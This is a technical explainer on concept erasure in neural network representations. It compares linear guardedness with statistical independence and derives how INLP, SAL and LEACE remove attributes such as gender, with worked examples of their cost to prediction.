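# Linear guardedness and statistical independence: what each way of removing a concept from a representation costs in prediction

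## Two standards for removing a concept, and the question of what they cost

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal representations so that they no longer reveal a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Engineers use it to keep a classifier from acting on a protected attribute. Researchers use it to test whether a model relies on a piece of information by deleting it and seeing what changes. Erasure methods are judged by one of two standards: linear guardedness, which requires that no linear classifier can recover the attribute, and statistical independence, which requires that no method can. Erasure may also make a model's predictions worse, by an amount that depends on which standard the method meets and on what uses the edited representations afterwards.

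### A language model that reveals the writer's gender

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the usual construction in two parts. A large network turns the text into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. A matrix then turns the vector into one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The vector is the representation, X. The part that predicts from it is the prediction head, and what it predicts is the target, Y. The target is the next token for a language model, but it might be the profession of a biography's subject for a classifier built on the same vectors.

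The concept, Z, is the attribute to be removed. Here it is the writer's gender, which the experiments below treat as binary. To test whether the representation X contains information about Z, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from X. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine the numbers in other ways, for instance by multiplying them together.

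In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots role-play male and female users in 2,400 conversations and recorded the 5,120-dimensional vectors that LLaMa2Chat-13B computed for them. Their best linear probe correctly identified the user's gender in 94% of 480 held-out conversations. When they pushed the vectors along a direction that a similar probe had found, the model's answers to 30 questions shifted to match the assigned gender in 93% of cases, so the model used the gender information that the probe detected. However, role-played users may write more stereotypically than real people do.

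Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used GPT-4 to rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles, one with features that sociolinguists associate with women (hedges, tag questions, "we" for "I", expressive adjectives) and one without them. A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct told the styles apart with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of a sign-off name with only 71.7%. The writer's true gender is a noisier label than style or sign-off name, but text by real people still contains information about it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that classifiers as simple as logistic regression, the standard linear probe, predicted the gender of Reddit commenters better than a naive guess.

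An eraser is a function that edits representations to remove a concept, and its output is the edited representation, R. Unless stated otherwise, the eraser computes R from X alone, without using the writer's gender or the original text. Leakage is whatever a probe can still recover about Z from R.

### Loss and information in bits

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so a model that gave the true next token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

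The entropy H(Y) is the lowest average log loss a predictor can achieve by giving the same probabilities every time. It is 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss a predictor can achieve when it can use X in any way.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose one of two words must come next, women choose the first 90% of the time and men 10%, and half the writers are women. Knowing the writer's gender then lowers uncertainty about the word from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between gender and word is 0.53 bits.

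Excess loss is the rise in the lowest achievable loss when R replaces X:

$$H(Y\mid R)-H(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y)-I(R;Y).$$

The excess loss is never negative, because a vector computed from X alone cannot hold more information about Y than X does (the data-processing inequality). If X in the two-word example contains the writer's gender and nothing else useful for prediction, an eraser that deletes gender completely has an excess loss of 0.53 bits. If the choice of word is unrelated to gender, the same deletion can have an excess loss of zero.

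### The claim that removal must raise the loss

The two-word example illustrates a general argument. Text comes from people whose traits, beliefs and aims shape what they write next. A model that works out who is probably writing will predict better than one that does not, so training for prediction favors models that do this. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles by three types of author: one believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets. He then trained a small recurrent network on the articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's vector at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial vector to the average for one type of author, 89% of the generated propositions fitted that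 type.

In this toy world, the author's type determines which propositions can appear, so inferring the type helps prediction as much as it possibly could. Gender constrains ordinary prose far less, but the argument holds as long as gender constrains the text somewhat, beyond what the rest of the representation conveys.

The claim under test is that preventing a model from representing a hidden fact about the source of a text should make the model worse at predicting the text.

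A model may represent a fact it does not need, and deleting a fact that does not bear on the target need not make prediction worse. Van Koevering and Field found that the gender of a sign-off name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses, although their probe could partly detect it. The response measurements come from GPT-4, the paper's default model, and the probe results from Llama, so together they are suggestive at most.

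*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the whole text does. If two openings give different evidence about the writer, and the difference changes what is likely to follow, a belief state has to keep them apart. The definition allows that evidence to be stored along a single direction in the vector, where a linear probe can find it, or in a nonlinear combination of coordinates. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports belief states in linear form inside trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. This finding concerns what training tends to produce, and optimal prediction does not require a linear form. An eraser that removes only the linear form may therefore leave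 the information available to any predictor that can use a nonlinear one.

### Guardedness relative to a family of probes

To make "preventing" precise one has to say what kind of reader the eraser should defeat. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the measure. Their motivating case is a batch of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, which must include those that ignore their input, and define

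$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log f(Z\mid X)\right].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X)$ is the lowest log loss that the predictor family $\mathcal V$ can achieve when predicting Z from X, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the lowest it can achieve without X. The difference is the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Z)$. When the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. When the family is small, a representation that encodes Z in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with Z but little usable information, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also increase when X is processed, for example by decryption.

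Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turned this into a standard for erasers. An eraser ε-guards the representation against the concept, relative to a family 𝒱, if $I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Z)<\varepsilon$. For example, if Z is gender and 𝒱 is the family of linear probes, the best probe must improve by less than ε bits on always predicting the overall proportions of men and women.

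*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a linear eraser of that name, generalises the definition from log loss to any set of losses. A representation guards Z relative to a family of probes and a set of losses if, for each of those losses, the best probe in the family does at least as badly on this representation as the best probe would on any other. Equivalently, no probe in the family beats the best constant guess, whose loss the paper calls the trivially attainable loss. For log loss, this is the same as requiring Ravfogel and colleagues' condition to hold for every ε above zero.

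Linear guardedness restricts the family to linear probes and covers every loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as log loss and squared error. If the family is unrestricted, guardedness means that R and Z are statistically independent, or I(R;Z) = 0, so R has the same distribution for women as for men. Enlarging the family cannot raise the best probe's loss, so guardedness against a large family implies guardedness against every smaller one that contains the constant guesses.

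That independence implies linear guardedness also has a direct proof. If R is independent of Z, then for any probe f

$$\mathbb E\left[-\log f(Z\mid R)\right]=\mathbb E_R\,\mathbb E_Z\left[-\log f(Z\mid R)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_R\left[H(Z)\right]=H(Z),$$

because once R is fixed the probe is making a fixed guess about Z, and no fixed guess has an average loss below the entropy. The same two steps work for any other loss, with the trivially attainable loss in place of H(Z).

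Linear guardedness does not imply independence, as a four-point example similar to one from Ravfogel and colleagues shows. Let R have two coordinates, with women's vectors at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all four equally often. Log loss is convex in a linear probe's score, so the probe's average loss on the women is at least its loss at their midpoint, the origin. The same holds for the men, whose midpoint is also the origin. At the origin the probe gives both groups the same probability, so it can do no better than a constant guess, and R is linearly guarded. (*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness requires only equal group averages.) But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a predictor that multiplies them recovers the full bit of information about gender.

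The restriction to convex losses matters in this example. A linear rule that predicts "woman" when the coordinates sum to more than 1 is right for three of the four points, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This does not contradict linear guardedness, because accuracy is not a convex loss, but it shows that the guarantee is narrower than the phrase "no linear classifier" suggests. A linear probe trained to its optimum on log loss would not learn this rule and would output a constant.

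*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an eraser such as LEACE estimates averages and covariances from a finite sample, so it guarantees linear guardedness on that sample but not necessarily on new data. The paper also notes that nonlinear probes may still recover the concept, and it classes erasers designed to produce independence separately, as "distributional" methods.

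### Three costs of erasure

The word "cost" is as ambiguous as "preventing". Excess loss, as defined above, measures how much information about the target is no longer in R at all. It assumes a predictor of unlimited power, so it depends only on the eraser and the data.

Real prediction heads are limited, so a second measure is the change in loss after retraining a head from a given family 𝒱 on the edited vectors, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$. It can be positive even when the excess loss is zero. For example, if the next word depends on gender and R has the four-point form, R keeps all the information, but a linear head choosing between two words cannot use it. In principle the change can also be negative, since an eraser might put the target into a form that the head can use more easily. This cannot happen with a linear eraser and a linear head, because together they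 form a linear head on X.

The last of the three measures is the damage to a frozen model, whose later parts are unchanged and receive vectors unlike any in training. If the original head was the best of its type for X, this damage is at least as large as the damage with a retrained head, since retraining can only help. If the original head also used all the information X contains about Y, the excess loss is the smallest of the three.

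*LEACE* reports both practical kinds of measurement. Removing gender from the vectors that the language model BERT computes for short biographies lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, so some of the initial drop came from a mismatch between the classifier and its new input. The remaining 1.2 points are an upper limit only on the loss of a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one might have lost less.

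The frozen-model figures are much larger. In the language model LLaMA 7B, the same authors removed linearly readable part-of-speech information from the input to every layer without retraining anything, and the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the increase. The experiment does not show how much the model would have recovered with training. SAL, an older eraser that also achieves linear guardedness, raised the loss to 3.24. Both erasers met the same standard for the same concept, so the 1.5-bit gap between them comes from how each one edits the vectors, not from hiding part of speech itself.

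## How INLP and LEACE block linear probes

SAL and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) both hid part of speech from linear probes, but SAL raised LLaMA's loss by 1.5 bits per byte more than LEACE did. Methods that achieve linear guardedness can therefore differ in which directions they delete from the vectors and where they put the vectors afterwards. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds its directions by training probes, while LEACE computes them from averages and covariances.

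### INLP: train a probe, delete its direction, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built INLP on a simple property of linear probes. A linear probe for a binary concept has one vector of weights, w, and bases its prediction on the score w·x. The vectors with a score of zero form the probe's null space. Projecting x onto the null space means subtracting the part of x that lies along w:

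$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w .$$

Every projected vector has a score of zero, so this probe now makes the same prediction for all of them. Because the projection is orthogonal, it moves each vector the shortest distance needed to bring its score to zero.

A new probe trained on the projected vectors can often still find the concept along some other direction, so INLP repeats the step:

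1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the current vectors.
2. If its accuracy is close to the base rate (the accuracy of always guessing the most common category), stop.
3. Otherwise, project the original vectors onto the set where this probe and all earlier ones have a score of zero, and return to step 1.

Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds on a binary concept delete at most n dimensions. For a concept with k categories, the probe has k weight vectors, so a single round can delete up to k dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, using 35 for a set of word vectors, 100 for word counts and 300 for BERT's vectors. To apply INLP to a trained classifier, they inserted the projection just before its last layer and retrained only that layer.

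Accuracy near the base rate is a weak reason to stop when one category is rare. Suppose 10% of writers are women, and some feature of the vector doubles the odds that the writer is a woman, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. The most accurate guess is still "man" for everyone, so accuracy stays at 90%. But a probe could lower its log loss by using the feature, so the vectors are not linearly guarded.

Guarding a whole dataset does not guard every part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe might still recover gender among nurses alone after INLP has hidden it across all professions. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's probe on examples from one randomly chosen class, such as a single profession.

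### Why INLP deletes too many directions

A two-dimensional example shows where the extra rounds come from. Half the writers are women, whose vectors average (1, 0), and half are men, whose vectors average (−1, 0). Within each group the two coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. The difference between the groups adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, so the covariance matrix of all the vectors together is

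$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Women and men differ on average only in the first coordinate, x₁, but the best linear probe uses x₁ − x₂ as its score. The second coordinate, x₂, rises and falls with the noise in x₁, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise and reduces the variance within each group from 2 to 1. If both groups are normally distributed, the probe is right 84% of the time.

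INLP now deletes the direction (1, −1), which replaces both coordinates with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. That average is 1/2 for a typical woman and −1/2 for a typical man, so a new probe is still right 67% of the time. A second round deletes the only remaining direction. Deleting only the first coordinate would have made the group averages equal and kept x₂ intact.

INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is generally not the direction in which the group averages differ. If a is the difference between the two group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, a linear probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹a, because it gives less weight to noisy directions. Unless Σ⁻¹a is parallel to a, projecting it away leaves part of the difference, which the next probe can use. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial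 Concept Erasure*, used this argument to prove that INLP does not find the smallest set of directions to remove for least-squares probes.

The number of rounds also depends on the units and axes used to write the vectors, as the title of *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) states in general terms. Rescaling the example so that its covariance matrix is the identity makes Σ⁻¹a parallel to a, so INLP with a least-squares probe finishes in one round instead of two. The round count therefore does not support the conclusion in *Null It Out* that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors.

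Two later methods needed only one direction for gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduced RLACE, which trains a probe to lower its loss while adjusting a projection of fixed rank to raise that loss. On BERT's vectors for biographies, one RLACE direction reduced a gender probe's accuracy to about the base rate, while INLP needed about 100 directions. Mean projection is simpler and projects once along the difference between the two group averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), it guarded gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

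### Linear guardedness means equal averages

Mean projection works because of a theorem in *LEACE*. If the concept has k categories, each with positive probability, then R is linearly guarded exactly when its average μᵢ within each category i equals its average μ over everyone.

To prove that equal averages are enough, take any linear probe f(r) = Ar + b and any loss L that is convex in the probe's output. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within category i, therefore,

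$$\mathbb E\left[L(f(R),i)\mid Z=i\right]\ \ge\ L\big(\mathbb E[f(R)\mid Z=i],\,i\big)=L(A\mu_i+b,\,i)=L(A\mu+b,\,i).$$

The first equality holds because f is linear, and the second because the averages are equal. The last expression is the loss of a probe that outputs Aμ + b for every input. Averaging over the categories shows that f does no better than this constant probe, and so no better than the best constant probe.

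The converse needs only log loss. Start from the best constant guess, which gives each category its overall probability P(Z = i), and ask whether small nonzero weights would help. Let Zᵢ be 1 for members of category i and 0 for everyone else, and let aᵢ be the weights that produce the score for category i. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss in aᵢ at this starting point is

$$\mathbb E\big[(P(Z=i)-Z_i)\,R\big]=P(Z=i)\,(\mu-\mu_i)=-\operatorname{Cov}(R,Z_i).$$

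If μᵢ differs from μ, the slope is not zero, so a small step in the weights gives a linear probe a lower loss than the constant guess. Linear guardedness therefore requires the averages to be equal. Since guardedness for log loss already requires equal averages, a representation that is linearly guarded for log loss is also linearly guarded for every other convex loss.

The last equality in the slope formula implies that the averages are equal exactly when every coordinate of R has zero covariance with every Zᵢ. One can thus check linear guardedness on a dataset by computing k averages, without training a probe. *LEACE* also shows that the averages are equal exactly when every linear prediction head on R has the same average score in every category. A linear head for professions would then give women and men the same average score for "surgeon", although the scores could still be more spread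 out in one group.

### Deriving the LEACE formula

LEACE is the affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest edit. An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + c, with P a matrix and c a fixed vector. Let μ now be the average of X, and let Σ_XZ be the matrix whose i-th column is Cov(X, Zᵢ). Since

$$\operatorname{Cov}(PX+c,\,Z)=P\,\Sigma_{XZ},$$

the edited vectors are linearly guarded exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero.

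The i-th column equals P(Z = i)(μᵢ − μ), so the columns point from the overall average to the category averages. They add up to zero, because the Zᵢ add up to 1 and a constant has zero covariance with any variable. At most k − 1 of them are therefore linearly independent, so an affine eraser needs to delete at most k − 1 directions. This maximum is one for gender and 17 for the 18 part-of-speech tags in one of the *LEACE* experiments, whereas 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions and a probe still scored above the base rate.

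SAL (spectral attribute removal) satisfies the same condition with an orthogonal projection. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) used a singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, then deleted the top ones. Deleting every direction with nonzero covariance guarantees linear guardedness. For a binary concept, this is the same as mean projection.

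Many matrices satisfy the condition, and LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared edit, E‖r(X) − X‖². The best c leaves the overall mean unchanged, so only P remains to be found, which takes three steps.

**Whiten.** Subtract the average and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is again the covariance matrix of X. The coordinates of the result, W(X − μ), are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

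**Project.** In whitened coordinates, the columns of WΣ_XZ span the directions that covary with the concept. We can rotate the axes so that the first few span exactly this subspace. Each original coordinate of X is its average plus a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. The matching coordinate of R must also be a weighted sum, but with zero weight on every axis in the subspace, since otherwise it would covary with the concept. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared edit to this coordinate is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The smallest edit therefore sets the weights on the subspace's axes to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which is an orthogonal projection in whitened space.

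**Unwhiten.** Multiplying by W⁻¹ and adding back the average returns the vectors to their original scale.

Writing Π for the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that covaries with the concept, the three steps combine into

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

The argument applies to each coordinate separately, in any basis, so the same formula minimizes the mean squared change in every linear score v·x at once.

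For a binary concept the formula reduces to one that can be compared with INLP. With a again the difference between the group averages and w = Σ⁻¹a the weights of the least-squares probe,

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot a}\,a .$$

LEACE and the first round of INLP both cancel this probe's score, but LEACE moves the vector along a and INLP moves it along w. Only moving along a can make the group averages equal in one step. If the vectors have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, w and a are parallel, so the two moves are the same. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case LEACE is the same as the common practice of subtracting a concept's direction from a model's vectors.

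### A smaller edit keeps no more information

In the two-dimensional example, w is proportional to (1, −1) and a to (1, 0). LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared edit is the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Mean projection, which is the same as SAL in this example, maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). Its mean squared edit is the variance of x₁, which is 3.

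| | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared edit | Linearly guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) | 1 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | yes |
| Orthogonal projection along a | (0, x₂) | 3 | yes |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | yes |

LEACE makes a smaller edit than orthogonal projection because it replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂ instead of with zero. That prediction is x₂ itself, since the covariance of x₁ and x₂ and the variance of x₂ are both 1.

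The estimate adds no information, because LEACE computes it from x₂, which both methods keep. Since (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) can each be computed from the other, the mutual information I(R;Y) is the same for both erasers for any target Y, and so is the excess loss. The same holds in any number of dimensions for two affine erasers that delete the same directions. If two inputs become identical under one eraser, they differ only along deleted directions, so they also become identical under the other. Each eraser's output is an affine function of the other's, so a linear head retrained without a penalty on its weights also does equally well on both.

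The size of the edit affects a frozen head. Suppose a head trained on X uses the score x₁. After orthogonal projection, the score is always zero, and its mean squared error is 3. After LEACE, the score becomes x₂, which is correlated with the original score, and the error is 2. LEACE minimizes this error for every linear score that a frozen head might use, although a smaller error in the scores does not guarantee a smaller loss.

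In the LLaMA experiment, too, SAL deleted every direction that covaried with part of speech. Given the same vectors, it therefore kept exactly as much information as LEACE and differed only in where it placed them. An erasure method can also place the vectors with a goal other than keeping the edit small. SPLINCE, for example, preserves their covariance with the target.

An eraser that uses the concept label as well as X can make an even smaller edit. *LEACE* calls this version Oracle LEACE. It subtracts each group's average and adds back the overall average. In the example, it shifts women's vectors by (−1, 0) and men's by (1, 0), for a mean squared edit of 1, and the vectors keep both dimensions. However, it requires the writer's gender for every new text, and its output is no longer a function of X alone.

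LEACE needs two adjustments when it edits every layer of a network. Editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model might miss part of the concept. The *LEACE* experiments therefore fitted the erasers one layer at a time, each on vectors already edited at the earlier layers. LEACE can also lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection cannot do, and at some layers of some models the lengths grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, the experiments replaced P with a weighted average of P and SAL's projection whenever P would increase the total variance. Both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too, and the edited vectors stay linearly guarded.

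### What the guarantee covers on new data

LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the sample used to fit it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, likewise defines guardedness separately for a dataset and for the distribution it was drawn from.

An eraser fitted on a small sample of long vectors can leave much of the concept readable in new data. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* tests this with 1,024-dimensional vectors and a concept that deleting one known direction would guard. The eraser, mean projection, had to estimate that direction from a sample. The paper measures leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random member of one category above a random member of the other. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5. On independent data, AUROC was 0.881 when the eraser was fitted on 100 examples, 0.683 with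 2,000 and 0.572 with 8,000.

Errors of this kind arise because a small sample gives a noisy estimate of the difference between the group averages. If each coordinate has variance 1 within each of two equally large groups, the estimate has an expected squared error of 4d/n, for d dimensions and n examples. With 1,024 dimensions, that is about 41 for 100 examples and 0.5 for 8,000. With a small sample, the eraser can therefore delete a direction that is mostly noise and leave much of the real difference in place. LEACE also has to estimate the covariance matrix. The same paper tested a version of LEACE that stabilises this estimate on two real datasets. With 100 examples, it left an AUROC of 0.876 on the first and 0.927 on the second. These fell to 0.647 with 6,000 examples on the first and 0.626 with 4,000 on the second.

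Testing the eraser on the data used to fit it does not reveal the problem. He and colleagues note that after LEACE, a linear probe trained to its optimum on those data outputs a constant, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5 no matter how much the concept would leak on other data.

Cross-validation within the fitting data misleads in the opposite direction. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) proved this for mean projection and a classifier that assigns each vector to the category with the nearer average. After the projection, both categories have the same average. Holding out one woman's vector moves the women's average slightly away from it and leaves the men's unchanged. Her vector is now closer to the men's average, so the classifier mislabels it. The same happens to every other vector that is not exactly at the average.

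Johansson also ran INLP on product reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the concept, and found cross-validated accuracy well below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy below chance is a form of leakage. When the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples, an algorithm that grouped dissimilar vectors together often recovered the original labels perfectly. This worked even when the labels were random, because the projection had encoded them in the data.

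Fitting the eraser on one part of the data and testing it on another avoids both problems. If a linear probe still beats the base rate on the held-out part, this does not contradict the theorem, since the eraser may have had too few examples to fit.

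## Why a linearly guarded representation can keep all its information

Linear guardedness requires only that the group averages be equal. INLP and LEACE meet that condition by deleting directions, but an eraser can also meet it by rearranging the vectors without deleting anything. A representation can therefore be linearly guarded without losing any information about the target, and any information that LEACE loses results from how it edits the vectors.

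### Four points that keep both bits

Suppose the representation X is a single number that takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. Men's texts have the values 1 and 2, and women's texts have 3 and 4. X then holds 2 bits of information, one of which is the writer's gender. A linear probe can easily predict gender by testing whether X is above 2.5.

Now relabel the four values:

$$1\mapsto -1,\qquad 2\mapsto +1,\qquad 3\mapsto -2,\qquad 4\mapsto +2.$$

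Both groups now average zero, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess on log loss or any other convex loss. But the absolute value is 1 for every man and 2 for every woman, so a probe that takes absolute values identifies gender every time.

The relabelling is also one-to-one, so R determines X. Invertible changes like this one leave mutual information unchanged, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. R still holds 2 bits, and I(R;Y) equals I(X;Y) for every target Y, so the excess loss is always zero.

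A limited prediction head can still fail to use much of this information. Suppose the target is the earlier choice between two words, which women and men make in opposite 90–10 proportions. X then contains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the word. A nonlinear head can infer the writer's gender from the absolute value of R and reach a loss of 0.469 bits, the lowest possible with X itself.

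A linear head recovers none of the 0.531 bits. The word depends on X only through gender, so the average of R before each word is a weighted average of the two group averages, which are both zero. R therefore linearly guards the word as well as gender, and the head's best loss is 1 bit. On the original numbers, its best loss was 0.549 bits, slightly above the optimum because a logistic curve cannot jump from a flat 10% to a flat 90%.

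The same relabelling helps a linear head predict a different target, namely whether the original number was odd or even. On X, where odd and even values alternate, the best linear head has a loss of about 0.85 bits. On R, odd numbers are negative and even numbers are positive, so a linear head can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The damage to a linear head thus depends on how the target is related to the concept. It also depends on the number of classes, since Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear classifier with more than two classes can still leak a guarded binary concept.

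Even a linear probe can recover gender from R if it is restricted to odd numbers, where R is −1 for men and −2 for women. The same is true of gender among nurses after INLP. He et al. call such dependence within a subgroup conditional leakage.

Equal averages do force a loss if X takes only two values, one for men and one for women, because the two values become identical and all information about gender is lost. For a binary concept and a representation with finitely many values, this happens only when exactly two of the values give any evidence about the concept. If three or more values do, the new values need to satisfy only a single linear equation, which always has solutions in which all the values differ.

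### What LEACE deletes in one dimension and in many

LEACE cannot perform the relabelling above, because it is restricted to affine functions, r(x) = Px + c. In one dimension P is a single number, and since X covaries with gender, P has to be zero. LEACE therefore turns all four values into their average, 2.5, and destroys both bits, including whether the number was odd or even, which is unrelated to gender. For the two-word target, the excess loss is the full 0.531 bits, and no head can reduce it.

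But in a vector with thousands of coordinates, LEACE still deletes only one direction for gender, the difference a between the group averages. Two vectors therefore become identical only if they differ exactly along that direction.

For example, suppose the vectors are the corners of a square, with women's at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and men's at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). LEACE deletes the first coordinate, which merges each woman's vector with a man's and removes all information about gender. If one woman's vector moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1), the difference between the women's and men's averages changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0.05). No two of the four points lie on a line in this new direction, so all four stay distinct after LEACE and both bits of information survive.

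Vectors from a real network are more like the second case. If no two vectors in a finite set differ only along the deleted directions, the projection is one-to-one on that set, so its excess loss there is zero for every target.

However, this zero is of little use for judging practical prediction. In the tilted square, vectors that would have merged end up only about 0.05 apart, and mutual information does not depend on distance. A predictor of unlimited power can tell any two distinct vectors apart by memorising them, but memorising does not help with new texts. Continuous distributions are more useful, because with them a predictor has to rely on how each group's vectors are spread out.

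### What survives in continuous data

In one important case LEACE hides the concept from every probe. Suppose the vectors in each category i follow a normal distribution with its own average μᵢ but a shared covariance matrix S. After an affine edit r(x) = Px + c, the vectors in category i are still normal:

$$R\mid Z=i\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(P\mu_i+c,\ PSP^{\top}\big).$$

Linear guardedness makes Pμᵢ the same for every category, and the covariance matrix was already the same. A normal distribution has no other parameters, so R has the same distribution in every category and is independent of the concept. For affine erasers on data of this kind, linear guardedness is therefore equivalent to statistical independence. The two-dimensional example used earlier to compare INLP with LEACE is data of this kind if both groups are normal.

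Independence follows here because only affine erasers are allowed. A nonlinear eraser can satisfy linear guardedness on the same data while keeping all the information. For example, suppose a single coordinate x is normal with variance 1 in each group and has an average of 1 for women and −1 for men. LEACE again replaces every value with a constant. A nonlinear eraser could instead flip the sign of x only when |x| is above some threshold t. With t = 0 it flips every value, so the women's average becomes −1. With a very large t it flips almost nothing, so their average stays near 1. At an intermediate threshold, t ≈ 1.79, the women's average is exactly zero, and by symmetry so is the men's.

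The result is linearly guarded, but applying the same flip again restores X, so no information is lost. A nonlinear probe can undo the flip and identify gender 84% of the time, the same as before the flip.

LEACE leaves part of the concept in the representation when the groups' covariances differ, because it does not equalize them. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with shifting one group's vectors to match the other group's average. The shift leaves the covariances unchanged, so nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept.

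As an example, suppose that one coordinate of the edited vectors is normal with an average of zero in both groups, but has variance 1 for men and 9 for women. If the groups are equally large, the best guess is "man" wherever the men's density is higher:

$$e^{-r^2/2}>\tfrac13\,e^{-r^2/18}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r^2<\tfrac94\ln 3\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |r|<1.57.$$

This rule correctly classifies 88% of men and 60% of women, or about 74% overall. The mutual information between the coordinate and gender is about 0.27 bits, but a linear probe trained on log loss recovers none of it.

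Much smaller differences in variance can matter when they occur in many coordinates. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, a single coordinate identifies gender correctly only 52% of the time. With 1,000 independent coordinates like this, a probe can add up their squares. The sum averages 1,000 for men and 1,200 for women, with standard deviations of about 45 and 54, so a threshold near 1,091 is right about 98% of the time. This calculation is idealised, because real coordinates are not independent and their variances need not all differ in the same direction, but it shows why checking one coordinate at a time can miss most of the leakage.

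### Free-form LEACE

LEACE's edit is the smallest only among affine erasers. In a blog post, EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, worked out the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness when the eraser can be any function of X. This eraser, free-form LEACE, uses the probability of each category given the whole vector, f(x) = E[Z | X = x]. For a binary concept, such as whether a text is by a woman, f(x) is the probability that a text with vector x is by a woman.

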